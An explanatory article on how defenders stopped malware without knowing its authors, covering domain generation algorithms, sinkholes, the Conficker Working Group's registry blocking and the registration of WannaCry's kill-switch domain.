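# Stopping malware without knowing who wrote it: sinkholes, kill switches, and the cases of Conficker and WannaCry

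## How can defenders stop a program without knowing who wrote it?

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. It may encrypt files for ransom, steal passwords, send spam or flood other people's websites with traffic. One way to stop it is to find and arrest the author, but attribution, which means establishing which person, group or state is behind an attack, can take years or fail altogether. Defenders can also act without attribution, because much malware depends on something outside the infected computer, most often an internet domain name, and anyone may register a domain name that is still free. In 2009 a volunteer coalition used this fact to keep the author of a worm called Conficker from reaching millions of infected computers. In 2017 a researcher halted another worm, WannaCry, by registering a single name. Neither the coalition nor the researcher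 knew who the attacker was. This kind of defence is culprit-agnostic, meaning that it works the same whoever the attacker is, and defenders can use it before attribution.

### Worms, botnets and command servers

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help. In *Conficker Summary and Review*, Piscitello (2010) distinguishes worms from viruses because worms both copy themselves and travel over a network. A worm can keep spreading without further instructions from its author. The author needs to communicate with the infected computers only to make them do something new, such as send spam or install a later version of the code.

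A botnet is a set of infected computers that take instructions from whoever controls the malware. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) mentions a recent takedown of one with 19 million machines. The controller usually works through a command server, from which the infected computers fetch instructions or new code. With peer-to-peer updates, infected computers instead pass new code to one another, so defenders have no central server to seize. Some botnets use both methods.

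A command server is useful only if the infected computers can find it, which gives defenders a way to stop the program. Gabriel Andrews, a law-enforcement officer who co-chairs a public safety group at ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, described how criminals and police have responded to each other in the session recorded in ICANN's *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026). Early malware carried the fixed numerical address of its server, and police seized that address. Criminals switched to a domain name, which they could point at a new server whenever they liked, and police seized the name. Criminals then wrote code that tries a changing series of domain names, including names that nobody has registered yet.

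### How a domain name leads to a server

Computers on the internet reach one another by numerical addresses. A domain name stands for such an address, and its last part, such as .com or .cn, is the top-level domain. An organisation called a registry runs each top-level domain and keeps the master list of names in it. The public mostly deals with registrars, the companies that sell names. ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023) puts the number of accredited registrars at more than two thousand.

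To register a domain name, a person pays a registrar, which checks that the name is available and sends the request to the registry. The registry adds the name to its list, and the new holder chooses the address it points to. ICANN, a non-profit founded in 1998, has contracts with the registrars and with the registries of generic top-level domains such as .com, but it does not police how people use their names. ICANN's *Domain Name Industry* calls its role "very limited" and lists spam and content control among the matters outside it. ICANN has even less control over country-code domains such as .cn, because their operators follow national law and their own policies.

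To look up a name, a computer sends it to a resolver, a server that the user's internet provider typically runs. The resolver queries the registry's name servers to find out which name servers the name's holder has chosen, then queries those for an address. The computer connects to that address. No step checks whether the holder is the person the program's author had in mind, so whoever registers the name first decides where the traffic goes.

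### A list that anyone can compute

A domain generation algorithm computes a fresh list of domain names, usually from the date, for infected computers to try. Malware writers adopted it to get ahead of blocklists. *From Throw-Away Traffic to Bots* (Antonakakis, Perdisci and colleagues, 2012) points out that blocklists grow only after someone has discovered a bad domain, often by hand.

A toy version fits in a few lines. Write the month, the day and the number of the name in a row, so that the first name for 14 March starts from 3141. Multiply by 37, add 11 and keep the last three digits. Divide the result by 26 and turn the remainder into a letter, counting a as 0 and z as 25. Then feed the three digits back in for the next letter, and stop after five. For 3141 the first round gives 116,228, which leaves 228; the remainder is 20, and the letter is u. Two days of output look like this:

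| Date | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | ufexe.example | fkvcn.example | qdyhw.example |
| 15 March | ahcjc.example | lmfcl.example | wrwhu.example |

Every infected computer whose clock shows 14 March generates the same three domain names without receiving a message from anyone. The author runs the same code in advance, registers one of the names, say fkvcn.example, and puts a command server behind it. An infected computer tries ufexe.example, gets no answer, then tries fkvcn.example and connects. The next day, the code generates a new set of names and infected computers stop using the old ones.

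But the rule is also on every infected machine. A researcher who takes the malware apart to find the rule (reverse engineering) can fill in the row for 15 March, or for any date next year, as easily as the author can. For *A Comprehensive Measurement Study of Domain Generating Malware* (2016), Plohmann, Yakdan and colleagues rebuilt the algorithms of 43 malware families and variants, computed their possible domains in advance and checked the registration status of more than 18 million names. By the time of *Open SESAME* (2023), DGArchive, the database that grew out of this work, had reached 99 algorithms and over 840 seeds. A seed is a starting value that makes the same algorithm produce a different list, as changing the 11 in the toy to a 12 would.

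The author still has the advantage, because the author needs only one free name on one day, while defenders have to hold every name on every day. For the toy algorithm, that means 1,095 names a year, which is affordable. Real algorithms can produce thousands of names a day under many top-level domains, and defenders have to persuade a separate registry for each top-level domain.

Not every algorithm gives defenders a head start. A malware author can replace the date with an input that nobody knows beforehand, such as a figure from that morning's newspaper, so both sides learn the list at the same time. *DGArchive* (Plohmann, 2015) places Conficker among the predictable, date-based algorithms and two other malware families, Torpig and Bedep, outside that class.

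### What a sinkhole does

Preemptive registration means registering or blocking a domain name before the malware's author can take it. Defenders who register a name usually point it at a sinkhole, a server they run to count the traffic from infected computers and stop it from going further. With the toy algorithm, the procedure would work as follows.

1. Some days before 14 March, defenders register all three names for that date and point them at the sinkhole's address.
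2. On 14 March an infected computer computes its list and looks up ufexe.example.
3. The lookup returns the sinkhole's address, and the infected computer connects there and sends its usual request for instructions.
4. The sinkhole records the time and the sender's address, and returns no instructions.
5. Defenders pass the recorded addresses to internet providers and national response teams, who can warn the owners.

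The last step matters because a sinkhole doesn't remove the malware. Somebody with access to the infected machine still has to do that and fix the weakness that let it in.

Security researchers do this routinely. Marcus Hutchins, who registered the WannaCry domain, wrote in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) that he had registered several thousand malware domains in the previous year. He would usually find an unregistered or expired control domain, point it at a sinkhole, gather data on the infections, and then study the code for a weakness he could exploit through the domain.

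Defenders can also redirect traffic at the resolver, by having it return a false address for known bad names. Nobody has to register the names, but this protects only the people who use that resolver. Alternatively, a registry can reserve a name, so that nobody can register it and lookups return no address. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Improving the Workflow of Fighting Botnets* (2022) recommends reserving names when speed matters, because this involves less legal procedure than a sinkhole. However, defenders then learn nothing about who is infected. The same brief describes a combined approach, in which registries reserve most of the names and researchers sinkhole a few.

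### Closing a channel or changing what the malware does

Holding a name can have two quite different effects, and which one defenders get depends on how the author wrote the code.

In Conficker's case, holding the domain names only denied the author a channel for sending new code. The author signed each new piece of code with a private key, and the copy of the worm on the infected computer checked the digital signature before running anything. Piscitello notes that Conficker rejected any code without a correct signature and that presumably only its author had the key. Defenders who held a name could therefore receive the worm's requests but could not send back an order to uninstall. The infected computers stayed infected and kept running the existing code, which continued to spread the worm.

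WannaCry tried to connect to one fixed domain and, as MalwareTech explains, shut itself down if the connection succeeded. A condition in malware's own code that makes it stop is a kill switch, whether or not the author meant it for that use. Digital signatures would not have protected WannaCry from being stopped this way, because any successful connection was enough and the program did not need to receive an instruction.

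To close a channel, defenders only need to reserve its domain names, whether or not they point them to a sinkhole. Reserving WannaCry's name would not have stopped it, because the program carried on when it got no answer. Somebody had to put a working server behind the name and keep it running. If defenders trying to close a channel miss one name on one day, the author can use it to send out new code with a new list of names, which makes the old names useless. If a kill-switch server goes down, any copy that starts during the outage runs as its author wrote it.

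In a middle case, the malware obeys unsigned instructions from whoever holds its domain name, so a defender who holds the name could issue commands. *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (Grooten, 2017) explains that sinkholing occasionally gives defenders control over the malware, but usually shows them how large an outbreak is and where.

### What a defender needs

Defenders first need a sample of the code. Without one, they can still watch for suspicious domain lookups. *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (2024) reports that machine-learning filters can recognise machine-generated domain names even when each name appears only once. Such a filter protects the network that runs it, but it cannot predict which names the malware will use next, so defenders cannot use it to register those names in advance.

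Defenders must then find a dependency in that sample, meaning anything outside the infected computer that the malware needs or checks. This is usually a domain name, but it can also be an account or a hosted service. Some malware has few dependencies that defenders can use. For example, a botnet that updates purely from peer to peer has no domain name for them to take over.

Finally, defenders need to take control of the dependency before the author does. Registering a single unclaimed domain name takes a few minutes and a small fee. Controlling a long list of names requires the cooperation of many registries, and ICANN's *Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) observes that no central hub exists to pass such lists on, so police must approach each registry separately.

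Before a registry blocks ten thousand domain names, it needs evidence that the names really come from the malware and that blocking them won't hurt anyone else. It doesn't need to know who wrote the malware. Identity matters only when the algorithm generates a name that somebody already owns, because defenders then have to find out whether that owner is the attacker or a bystander. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network found that this was true of fewer than 1% of the roughly 800,000 domains generated by the malware of Avalanche, a criminal network. Whether an owner is the attacker is a much narrower question than who wrote the malware, but it isn't always easy to answer, because criminals put up sites that look entirely legitimate, as John Crain of ICANN warned in the ICANN session.

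### Three meanings of "author unknown"

"Without knowing who wrote it" covers three situations that are easily confused. The author may never be identified. Investigators may identify who was responsible, but only months or years after defenders have acted. Or investigators may already know who is responsible, but that person lives where no police force will arrest them, so the author is out of reach rather than unknown.

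Defenders can register the domain names a program looks up whether or not they know who wrote it, but what they can expect afterwards depends on whether the author is identified and can be caught. If nobody ever finds the author, defenders have to hold the names for as long as infected computers keep looking them up, because no arrest will relieve them of the task. If the author is identified late, defenders have to rely on the names alone until then. An author who is known but out of reach can read about the defence in the news and write a version that gets round it.

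Defenders blocked Conficker's domain names and registered WannaCry's kill-switch domain without knowing who had written either program. Piscitello reports that registries agreed to block Conficker's names at a meeting on 3 February 2009, and that nine days later Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's authors. Almost three months after WannaCry, Grooten could still refer only to "the people behind" it. Neither fact shows whether anyone identified the authors later.

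## How did the Conficker Working Group cut the worm off from its author?

Conficker infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008. The worm appeared four weeks later, when many owners still hadn't installed the patch. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, cites measurements of how fast it spread. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed a monitoring network at SRI International, a non-profit research institute. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000.

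The Conficker Working Group brought together people from software companies, registries, antivirus firms and universities, and had no budget or formal structure of its own. Between November 2008 and April 2009 it faced five variants of the worm, which it labelled A, B, B++, C and E. Microsoft uses C for the group's B++ and D for the group's C.

| Variant | Released | Names per day | Top-level domains | Ways to receive new code |
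|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | Domain names |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | Domain names; a newer copy from an infected computer that attacks it |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | 250, the same as B | 8 | As B, plus a further route that needs no domain name |
| C | 5 March 2009 | 50,000 from 1 April, of which each computer tries 500 | 110 | Domain names; peer-to-peer updates |
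| E | 7 April 2009 | None of its own | None | Peer-to-peer updates |

Some of these dates vary between sources. Piscitello dates variant C to 20 February, probably because that is when Microsoft received reports of what it called C, and dates variant E to 1 April.

### Five hundred names a day

An infected computer needed the date to compute its list of domain names. Variant A got the date from one of six large websites, including Google and Baidu, so a wrong clock on the computer made no difference. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) reverse-engineered the worm in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* and found that it used the date in a formula to compute 250 names ending in .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz, then looked up each one. If a name led to a server, the worm tried to download a program from that server and run it. From 26 November, it went through the list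 every three hours.

Variant B used the same formula with different constants, so its list did not overlap with A's. It added three top-level domains, .cn, .ws and .cc, and went through its 250 daily names every two hours, starting on 1 January 2009. It could also spread through USB drives and by guessing weak passwords, so it reached machines that A could not. With both variants active, defenders had to control 500 names a day.

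Researchers soon extracted the formula, but a copy was useful only if its results matched the worm's exactly. In *Know Your Enemy*, Leder and Werner (2009) showed that each step used a sine and a logarithm and fed its result into the next step. When they built their own version with a different compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program), its logarithm function rounded differently at around the tenth to thirteenth digit. After a few hundred steps, their program's results no longer matched the worm's. A defender who relied on such a copy would have registered the wrong domain names and left the ones the worm used available.

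At first researchers bought the domain names. Support Intelligence, a security firm, registered 500 a day at its own expense, and a few other companies later contributed. According to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), buying names through registrars in eight top-level domains "quickly became unworkable". In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had used a similar defence against another botnet, Srizbi, holding its names for about two weeks before stopping for lack of money.

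The group turned to the registries instead, because a registry can withhold a domain name without anyone having to buy it. Three companies, VeriSign, Neustar and Afilias, managed all five top-level domains that variant A used, so three agreements were enough to close its channel. On 28 January the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks malware infections, set up a mailing list for the effort. Within a week, its members met ICANN and the registry operators in Atlanta. There the registries agreed to block the names, and ICANN agreed to consider the contractual waivers they needed.

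The daily work then became routine. Researchers computed the coming names and sent each registry its share, and the registry blocked or registered them before the day the worm would try them. On that day, members compared the worm's list with what the registries had done and looked into any name that already had an owner.

Variant B's additional top-level domains needed separate agreements. The .ws registry had cooperated early. Members worried more about .cn, whose operator has close ties to the Chinese government, and put some effort into preparing their request. The Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday. When the group announced its existence on 12 February, it held all of the roughly 5,000 Conficker domain names for the next ten days.

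### Why the defenders could not give the worm orders

The group pointed the names it had registered at six sinkhole servers. In early February it decided to pool their data at Georgia Tech, a university that competing security companies could accept as neutral. Companies could attach conditions to the use of their data. The Chinese side ran its own sinkhole, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict. Members used the records to count infections and look for sudden changes that might reveal a new variant.

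Those servers received a steady stream of requests for new code, but the worm's signature check kept the defenders from answering with a program that removed the worm. Symantec noted that anyone who works out a botnet's naming rule and communication protocol can in principle steal the botnet, and that Conficker's author knew this. Porras and colleagues reconstructed a five-step procedure for signing and checking new code.

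1. The author computes a fingerprint of the new program, a number M that changes if anything in the program changes.
2. The author encrypts the program, using M as the password.
3. The author raises M to a secret power, divides by a large number N and keeps the remainder. This remainder is the signature, and the author attaches it to the encrypted program.
4. The infected computer, which carries N and a second, public power, raises the signature to the public power and again keeps the remainder after dividing by N. The result is M.
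5. The computer decrypts the program with M, computes the fingerprint afresh, and runs the program only if the two fingerprints match.

As an example with small numbers, let N be 33, the secret power 7 and the public power 3. For a program with fingerprint 4, the author computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 after division by 33. The infected computer computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the fingerprint, so the computer accepts the program.

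Suppose a defender has written a removal program with fingerprint 5. Without the secret power, the defender has to find a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Because N is only 33, trying every number up to 32 soon turns up 14. But variant A used an N of more than 300 digits and variant B one of more than 1,200, and Leder and Werner judged forging a signature practically impossible.

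One possible weakness was MD6, the method variant B used to compute fingerprints. Its inventors had published it only that October, and their code contained a programming error. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) confirmed that B contained the same error but found that nobody could use it to take control of infected computers. Variant C, released two weeks after the error became widely known, already included the official correction.

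### The author's reply

The author released B++ four days after the group announced itself. SRI's researchers found that 86% of its code was similar to B's, and SRI International's *Conficker Diary* (2009) reports that B++ computed the same domain names as B. The main addition was a way to receive new code without contacting a particular domain. Four days is a short time, so the author may have started before the announcement. Registries had been blocking names since early February, and a news article on 6 February had mentioned plans to register them in advance.

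Variant C was a much larger change. On 6 March a member of the group reported that a B-infected computer kept for observation had acquired a new program. Porras and colleagues traced the start of its spread to 5 March, universal time, and estimated that as little as 15% of B's code had survived unchanged. They published a first analysis on 8 March. The finding that alarmed the group most, reported in Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), was that from 1 April the new variant would generate 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains.

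Conficker C's choice of top-level domains also made it harder to block. Of the eight that A and B had used, C kept only .cn, dropping .com, .net and the others whose registries had spent a month learning to block Conficker's names. Nearly all of the new domains belonged to individual countries, so the group had to start again with registries that had not yet agreed to help.

Computers with A or B had tried the whole list of names several times a day, but a computer with C picked 500 of the 50,000 at random and tried each once. It skipped any server address it had already received from another name in the same round. It also skipped addresses on a built-in blacklist, whose entries Leder and Werner traced to antivirus companies and Microsoft. If defenders pointed thousands of names at a single sinkhole address, each infected computer would contact it at most once per round, which made infections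 harder to count.

Several members considered peer-to-peer updates the most important addition. A computer infected with C scanned the internet for others with C, and any computer that held a correctly signed program could pass it on. The worm carried no list of other infected machines for defenders to seize. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) found that peers could load new code directly into the copy of C already running. Some members concluded that the 50,000 names were a decoy, meant to use up the defenders' time while the author relied on the peer-to-peer route.

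The author had worked quickly. Variant A came out 29 days after Microsoft's patch, and variant C three weeks after the group's announcement. The defenders had 27 days, from 5 March to 1 April, to persuade more than a hundred registries to cooperate.

### The names that slipped through

Conficker C could do little until it was on many machines. Computers infected with A and B were still checking their old lists of domain names, so whether the author could move them to C depended largely on how well the group kept control of the 500 daily names.

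Some machines upgraded to C on 5 March, and it isn't certain how the code reached them. Porras and colleagues suspected that the first case came through a domain name, but they had no recording of its network traffic. Other members reported upgrades through domain names soon afterwards. Leder and Werner, however, wrote that nobody had seen a successful download from one of the generated names until the middle of March. They also described a way to update the worm that blocking domains could not prevent. When another infected machine attacked a computer running B, that computer checked whether the attack came from Conficker and, if so, fetched the attacker's newer version of the worm.

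The later leaks are clearer. On 10 March and again on 17 March, the group failed to register a domain name it should have held, and more machines moved to Conficker C. The Rendon Group attributes the mistakes mostly to human error, including errors in generating the lists of domains. Its report mentions two missed names in the narrative but three in the review of what went wrong.

Conficker A and B together generated 15,500 domain names in March, so the group missed only roughly one in every 5,000 to 8,000. A missed name was harmless unless the author registered it before the end of the day it was generated for. Infected machines moved to Conficker C after the group missed these names, which suggests that the author was checking the list for gaps.

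The Rendon Group reports in its summary that nearly a million machines moved to C, but in its narrative it mentions only "a small percentage". Both could be right, because the smaller figure refers to 7 March, before the Working Group missed some of the domain names on 10 and 17 March. Over a million internet addresses showed signs of C in April, which fits the higher figure, although several computers can share one address and one computer can use several in turn.

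A million machines would have been a large part of the botnet. Porras and colleagues estimated in early 2009 that fewer than one million computers with A and fewer than three million with B were active at any one time, so a million would be at least a quarter of them. The Rendon Group reports that most researchers put the total above five million, which would make a million less than a fifth. On 19 March, one member of the group wrote to the others that they had lost the battle to keep A and B from becoming C. This was too gloomy, as later analysis showed that most of the infected machines never moved to C.

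### What one missed name costs

Every computer infected with variant A or B tried all 250 names on its list, so defenders had to hold every name to cut off the author. If they missed one and the author registered it, every computer with that variant could fetch new code from it, as long as the computer was online long enough to go through the list.

With C, a single name matters much less. Each computer tries 500 of the 50,000 names, so the chance that it tries any particular name on a given day is 500 ÷ 50,000, or 1%, and the chance that it doesn't is 99%. If the author holds k names, the chance that a computer misses all of them is about 0.99 multiplied by itself k times. The share of computers that the author reaches in a day is then:

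1 − 0.99^k

| Names the author holds that day | Share of C computers reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 431 | 99% |

A hundred names reach 63% of the computers rather than all of them, because some computers pick two or three of the author's names while others pick none. The real figures would have been somewhat lower. In tests by Porras and colleagues, an infected computer could take more than four hours to try its 500 names, so a machine that was on for only an hour would have tried a fraction of them. But the computers pick new names every day, so an author who obtained one name a day would have reached about 26% of the computers after 30 days.

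With C, small errors therefore did little harm, but a registry that refused to take part was a serious problem. C's daily list used 116 endings (a few countries have two, such as Peru with .pe and .com.pe), or about 431 names a day for each. If one registry had left its names open, the author could have registered all 431 and reached nearly every computer with C in a single day.

Peer-to-peer updates weakened the defence further, because each computer that received a signed program could have passed it on to others. One per cent of a million computers is 10,000, so even one missed domain name might have been enough to start an update that spread through the whole network.

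### The first of April

The group grew when the country registries joined. By late March its mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members worried that the worm's author might be reading it. In mid-March the group split into smaller teams for malware analysis, domain registration, sinkhole data and public relations, with a core team of about a dozen people. A cleanup team started work after 1 April. Secrecy also became more important. At the group's request, Leder and Werner left a section on exploitable flaws in Conficker out of the public version of their paper.

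T.J. Campana of Microsoft led the group at first and Rodney Joffe of Neustar led it later, but neither could give anyone orders. Many members had full-time jobs and checked lists at night and on weekends. Several told the Rendon Group afterwards that two or three paid staff might have prevented some of the March errors, though others thought mistakes would have happened anyway.

ICANN's staff contacted the country registries and sent each one the names it needed to block, while the Working Group supplied a briefing on the threat. ICANN had never tried to coordinate all the registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. The great majority agreed to help. A few replied that their national rules did not allow it, and some would not act without a court order.

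Conficker C's domain names could be as short as four letters, and Leder and Werner calculated that 150 to 200 of them each day in April would already belong to somebody. Defenders had to find out who owned each one.

Journalists had built up 1 April as the day of a great attack, but the worm's author sent nothing. The Rendon Group reports that the working group had successfully blocked all of the domain names. Piscitello is more cautious, writing that ICANN's staff and members of the working group had doubted beforehand that every registry would know about the problem or act in time, and that they did not expect to stop C completely. The Rendon Group also describes the working group as holding "as many C domains as they can". The blocking could hardly have been complete if some registries had refused to take part. The lack of an attack doesn't show that every name was blocked, because open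 names would have caused no harm if the author didn't register them.

Six days later the author updated the machines running C anyway, through the peer-to-peer route, which domain blocking could not stop. The new program, variant E, installed the spam program Waledac and a fake antivirus product meant to frighten people into paying for it. On 3 May E removed itself and left C in place, which led some researchers to suspect that the author had rented out the botnet for a month.

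### How much credit belongs to the blocking?

Members of the group regard keeping the botnet out of its author's hands as their greatest success. All but one of the 15 members the Rendon Group interviewed said that the group had succeeded, fully or with qualifications, in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. They were judging their own work, and core members also reviewed the draft. But they were harsh about cleanup, and several insisted that the history should not play down mistakes.

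The events of March are good evidence that the blocking mattered. When the group missed domain names, machines infected with A or B were updated to C, so the author evidently wanted those machines and could update them. The Rendon Group knows of no successful update through a missed name after 17 March, and millions of computers infected with A or B were still running the old code a year later. For those weeks at least, it is hard to explain why so many machines were not updated unless the blocking prevented it.

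The long silence after April is weaker evidence. The Rendon Group remarks that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest", and suggests that public attention may have scared the author off. After April, the author could still reach the machines with C through their peer-to-peer channel, which the defenders could not close by blocking names, yet appears to have sent them nothing after variant E. Something other than the blocking must have held the author back there, whether fear, loss of interest or a lack of customers, and the same thing could have protected the machines with A and B.

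Some country registries later told the group that they would stop blocking C's names. The blocking had been a real burden. Afilias alone had blocked more than 300,000 names when it spoke to InternetNews.com for *Conficker*, and it expected the total to exceed a million within the year. The Rendon Group considers the registries' departure a mainly symbolic loss, because A and B had infected far more computers and depended more heavily on domain names.

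The defence against Conficker A and B could fail on any day the group missed a name. Several members admitted that a determined author would eventually have found an error to exploit. At the March rate of two or three missed names a month, someone who checked the lists every day would have found a gap every ten to fifteen days. The group became more reliable. It corrected a fault in the database that produced the lists, registered names months in advance and checked them again just before their date. Even so, several more names got past the first check, and members registered them only at the last moment.

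## Why did registering one domain name stop WannaCry?

The Conficker Working Group had to hold 500 domain names a day. To stop WannaCry, Marcus Hutchins needed only one.

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, which encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin to restore them. The US government later attributed it to North Korea. The worm got in through a flaw in Windows file sharing, using an attack tool called EternalBlue. The tool reportedly came from the US National Security Agency, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked it. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the outbreak, but many computer owners hadn't installed it. In Britain, the worm locked hospital staff out of their computers, and doctors had to turn patients away.

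### Friday, 12 May 2017

Lee, Mercer and colleagues at Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, reported the earliest signs of the outbreak. Hutchins described his own day on MalwareTech. Neino (2017), the chief executive of Kryptos Logic, the security company that employed Hutchins, later told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* that the domain was registered at about 10 a.m. US Eastern time. The table gives British time, one hour ahead of universal time.

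| British time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:24 | Cisco's lookup service receives the first requests for WannaCry's domain name |
| Shortly before 10:00 | Cisco's decoy computers record a rise in scanning |
| About 10:00 | Hutchins checks a British threat-sharing site and sees nothing unusual |
| About 14:30 | He returns from lunch to find the site full of reports from hospitals |
| About 15:00 | He registers the domain name |
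| About 18:20 | Requests for the name reach their peak at Cisco |
| 18:23 | He asks a colleague to check whether the name will change |
| Around 19:30 | The two establish that the registration has stopped the worm |

Hospitals often catch ransomware, but this time many across the country had been hit at once, and Hutchins doubted that so many employees had opened the same malicious email. A fellow researcher known as Kafeine gave him a sample. Hutchins ran it on a test computer, saw it look up a domain name that nobody owned, and registered the name. The registration cost him $10.69, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*.

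While he waited for the new domain name to start working, Hutchins ran the sample again. It encrypted the dummy files on his test computer, then began connecting to random internet addresses through the port Windows uses for file sharing, which suggested that it was a worm. A few seconds after the domain went live, a researcher at Talos asked him for the sample, ran it, and got no result. Neither of them understood why, and Hutchins had no time to find out because his sinkhole servers were close to their limit. A large botnet he had redirected to them the week before was using up the bandwidth.

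Neino told Congress that the team identified "what looked like an anti-detection mechanism" and then registered the domain. Hutchins wrote that he registered it first and learned its purpose more than four hours later. His account is more credible, because he published it the next day and it includes the confusion. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry*, the company's own post from the end of May, also reports that nobody initially took the domain for a kill switch.

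### The false alarm

At 18:23, Hutchins still thought the domain might belong to a command server. He wanted to know whether the worm would switch to other names, as Conficker did every day, so that he could register those too. About five minutes later, his colleague told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Kafeine then pointed him to a message from Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, who had concluded the opposite.

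The colleague was evidently Jamie Hankins, who described the evening to TechCrunch two years later. For a few minutes the two men didn't know whether to keep the domain up or take it down. Hankins said it took them 45 minutes to understand a short piece of code that was "not complicated", while television news about the hospitals played in the background.

Hutchins settled the question by running the sample twice. With the domain working, nothing happened. He then changed a setting on the test computer so that the connection to the domain would fail, and the sample encrypted the files.

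The mistake was easy to make. The code had two branches, one leading to the attack and the other to an exit, and Hankins at first confused them. An author could just as easily have written a program that attacks when the domain answers, in which case registering the domain would have started the attack. Hutchins couldn't rule this out when he paid for the domain. He relied on his experience that registering an unclaimed domain found in malware usually does no harm.

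He could have run the same experiment first, in minutes, by having a server in his own laboratory answer for the domain. Waiting was also risky, because the worm was spreading and anyone else could have registered the name. But taking the domain down at 18:30 because of the wrong reading would have restarted the worm. Defenders who act before they understand the code therefore need to be as careful about undoing an action as about taking it.

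### What the code checked

In Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), posted that December, the company published a reconstruction of the check. In plain words, the program did the following:

```
request the web page at the fixed domain name
if a server answers:
    exit
otherwise:
    install the worm so that it starts with Windows
    attack other computers
    unpack the ransomware and encrypt the files here
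```

The program ran this test when it first arrived on a computer and again each time Windows restarted.

Suppose the worm infects computer A at noon, before anyone has registered the domain. It encrypts A's files and uses A to attack other computers. At four, after Hutchins has registered the domain, it breaks into computer B. The copy on B requests the domain, gets an answer from Hutchins's server and exits, so B keeps its files and doesn't attack anyone. A goes on attacking because its copy requested the domain before it was registered, but that copy stops scanning after 24 hours. If A restarts, the worm requests the domain again before scanning, gets an answer and exits.

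Registering the domain stopped each new copy of WannaCry from spreading further, which was enough to end the rapid growth. Copies that were already running kept breaking into other computers, and every new copy looked up the domain before exiting, so requests for it could keep rising for three hours after the registration.

### An off switch or a clumsy test?

Whoever wrote WannaCry has never explained the check. One theory is that they wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. Another is that they were trying to detect a sandbox, a closed test computer on which analysts run suspicious programs. Some sandboxes answer every lookup, even for an unregistered name, with an address of their own, so that malware behaves as it would on the open internet. A program that gets an answer for an unregistered name is therefore probably under analysis, and can exit before the analyst sees what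 it does.

Hutchins favours the sandbox theory and points to a precedent. Necurs, an earlier piece of malware, looks up five random domain names and exits if all of them return the same address. Necurs generates new names each time, so nobody can trigger the exit everywhere by registering one. WannaCry used the same name on every computer, so once a real server answered, every new copy exited as if it were in a sandbox. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie also considers the sandbox theory more likely, but notes that nobody can be certain.

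Grooten finds neither theory satisfactory. Malware authors know that researchers quickly register any free name they find, and there are much better ways to build an off switch or detect a sandbox. WannaCry's authors could also have registered the name themselves without putting a server behind it. The worm would still have spread and detected sandboxes, and nobody else could have used the name to stop it. Perhaps they didn't want to leave a purchase record.

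The domain name itself doesn't show whether the check was meant as a kill switch or a sandbox test. Lee and colleagues noticed that most of its characters lie on the upper two letter rows of a keyboard, as if someone had typed it at random. Random typing would be a way to get an unregistered name for either purpose. The sandbox theory is still better supported, because other malware demonstrably used a similar test, but it requires WannaCry's developers to have copied the idea badly.

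A third theory is that Hutchins planted the switch himself to look like a hero. Some people suggested this in August 2017, after US authorities arrested him for malware he had written as a teenager. Grooten rejects the theory because anyone who ran the sample could find the domain, and someone who wanted the credit would have hidden the switch so that nobody else found it first.

### Computers the switch could not help

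Registering the domain did not recover files that the worm had already encrypted. Paying the ransom didn't help either. Mackenzie warns that the attackers neither monitored the payments nor provided a decryption tool. Victims had to rely on backups.

The switch also failed on any computer that couldn't reach the domain. Many companies send web traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that filters it, but WannaCry ignored proxies and tried to connect directly. If the company blocked direct connections, the check failed and the worm kept running. Ullrich (2017), in *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary*, advised companies to make the domain reachable without a proxy, or to run their own kill switch by having an internal server answer for it. He also reported that the worm exited if it found a certain entry in the Windows settings database, and another security company released a tool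 that created this entry in advance.

Many network operators made matters worse by blocking the domain, as they normally would with a malware domain. Kryptos Logic believes that some firewall operators and internet providers did so for a time. Erik van Straten, a reader of Ullrich's post, commented that his provider had cut off his connection because his browser had looked up the name, though he had only visited a page that linked to it. An infected computer cut off this way could no longer have reached the kill switch, and the worm could have gone on to attack other computers on the same local network.

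### Keeping one server running

The defence depended on a server that two researchers in their early twenties were running from their homes. At about 8 a.m. on Saturday, a denial-of-service attack hit it. In such an attack, many computers flood a server with traffic so that genuine requests can't get through. The traffic came from Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices that Hutchins and Hankins had been tracking publicly. International Business Times (2017) reported that Hutchins thought the attackers had nothing to do with WannaCry's creators and only wanted to see the worm spread again. The server survived because the researchers had set it up to add rented capacity automatically as traffic grew.

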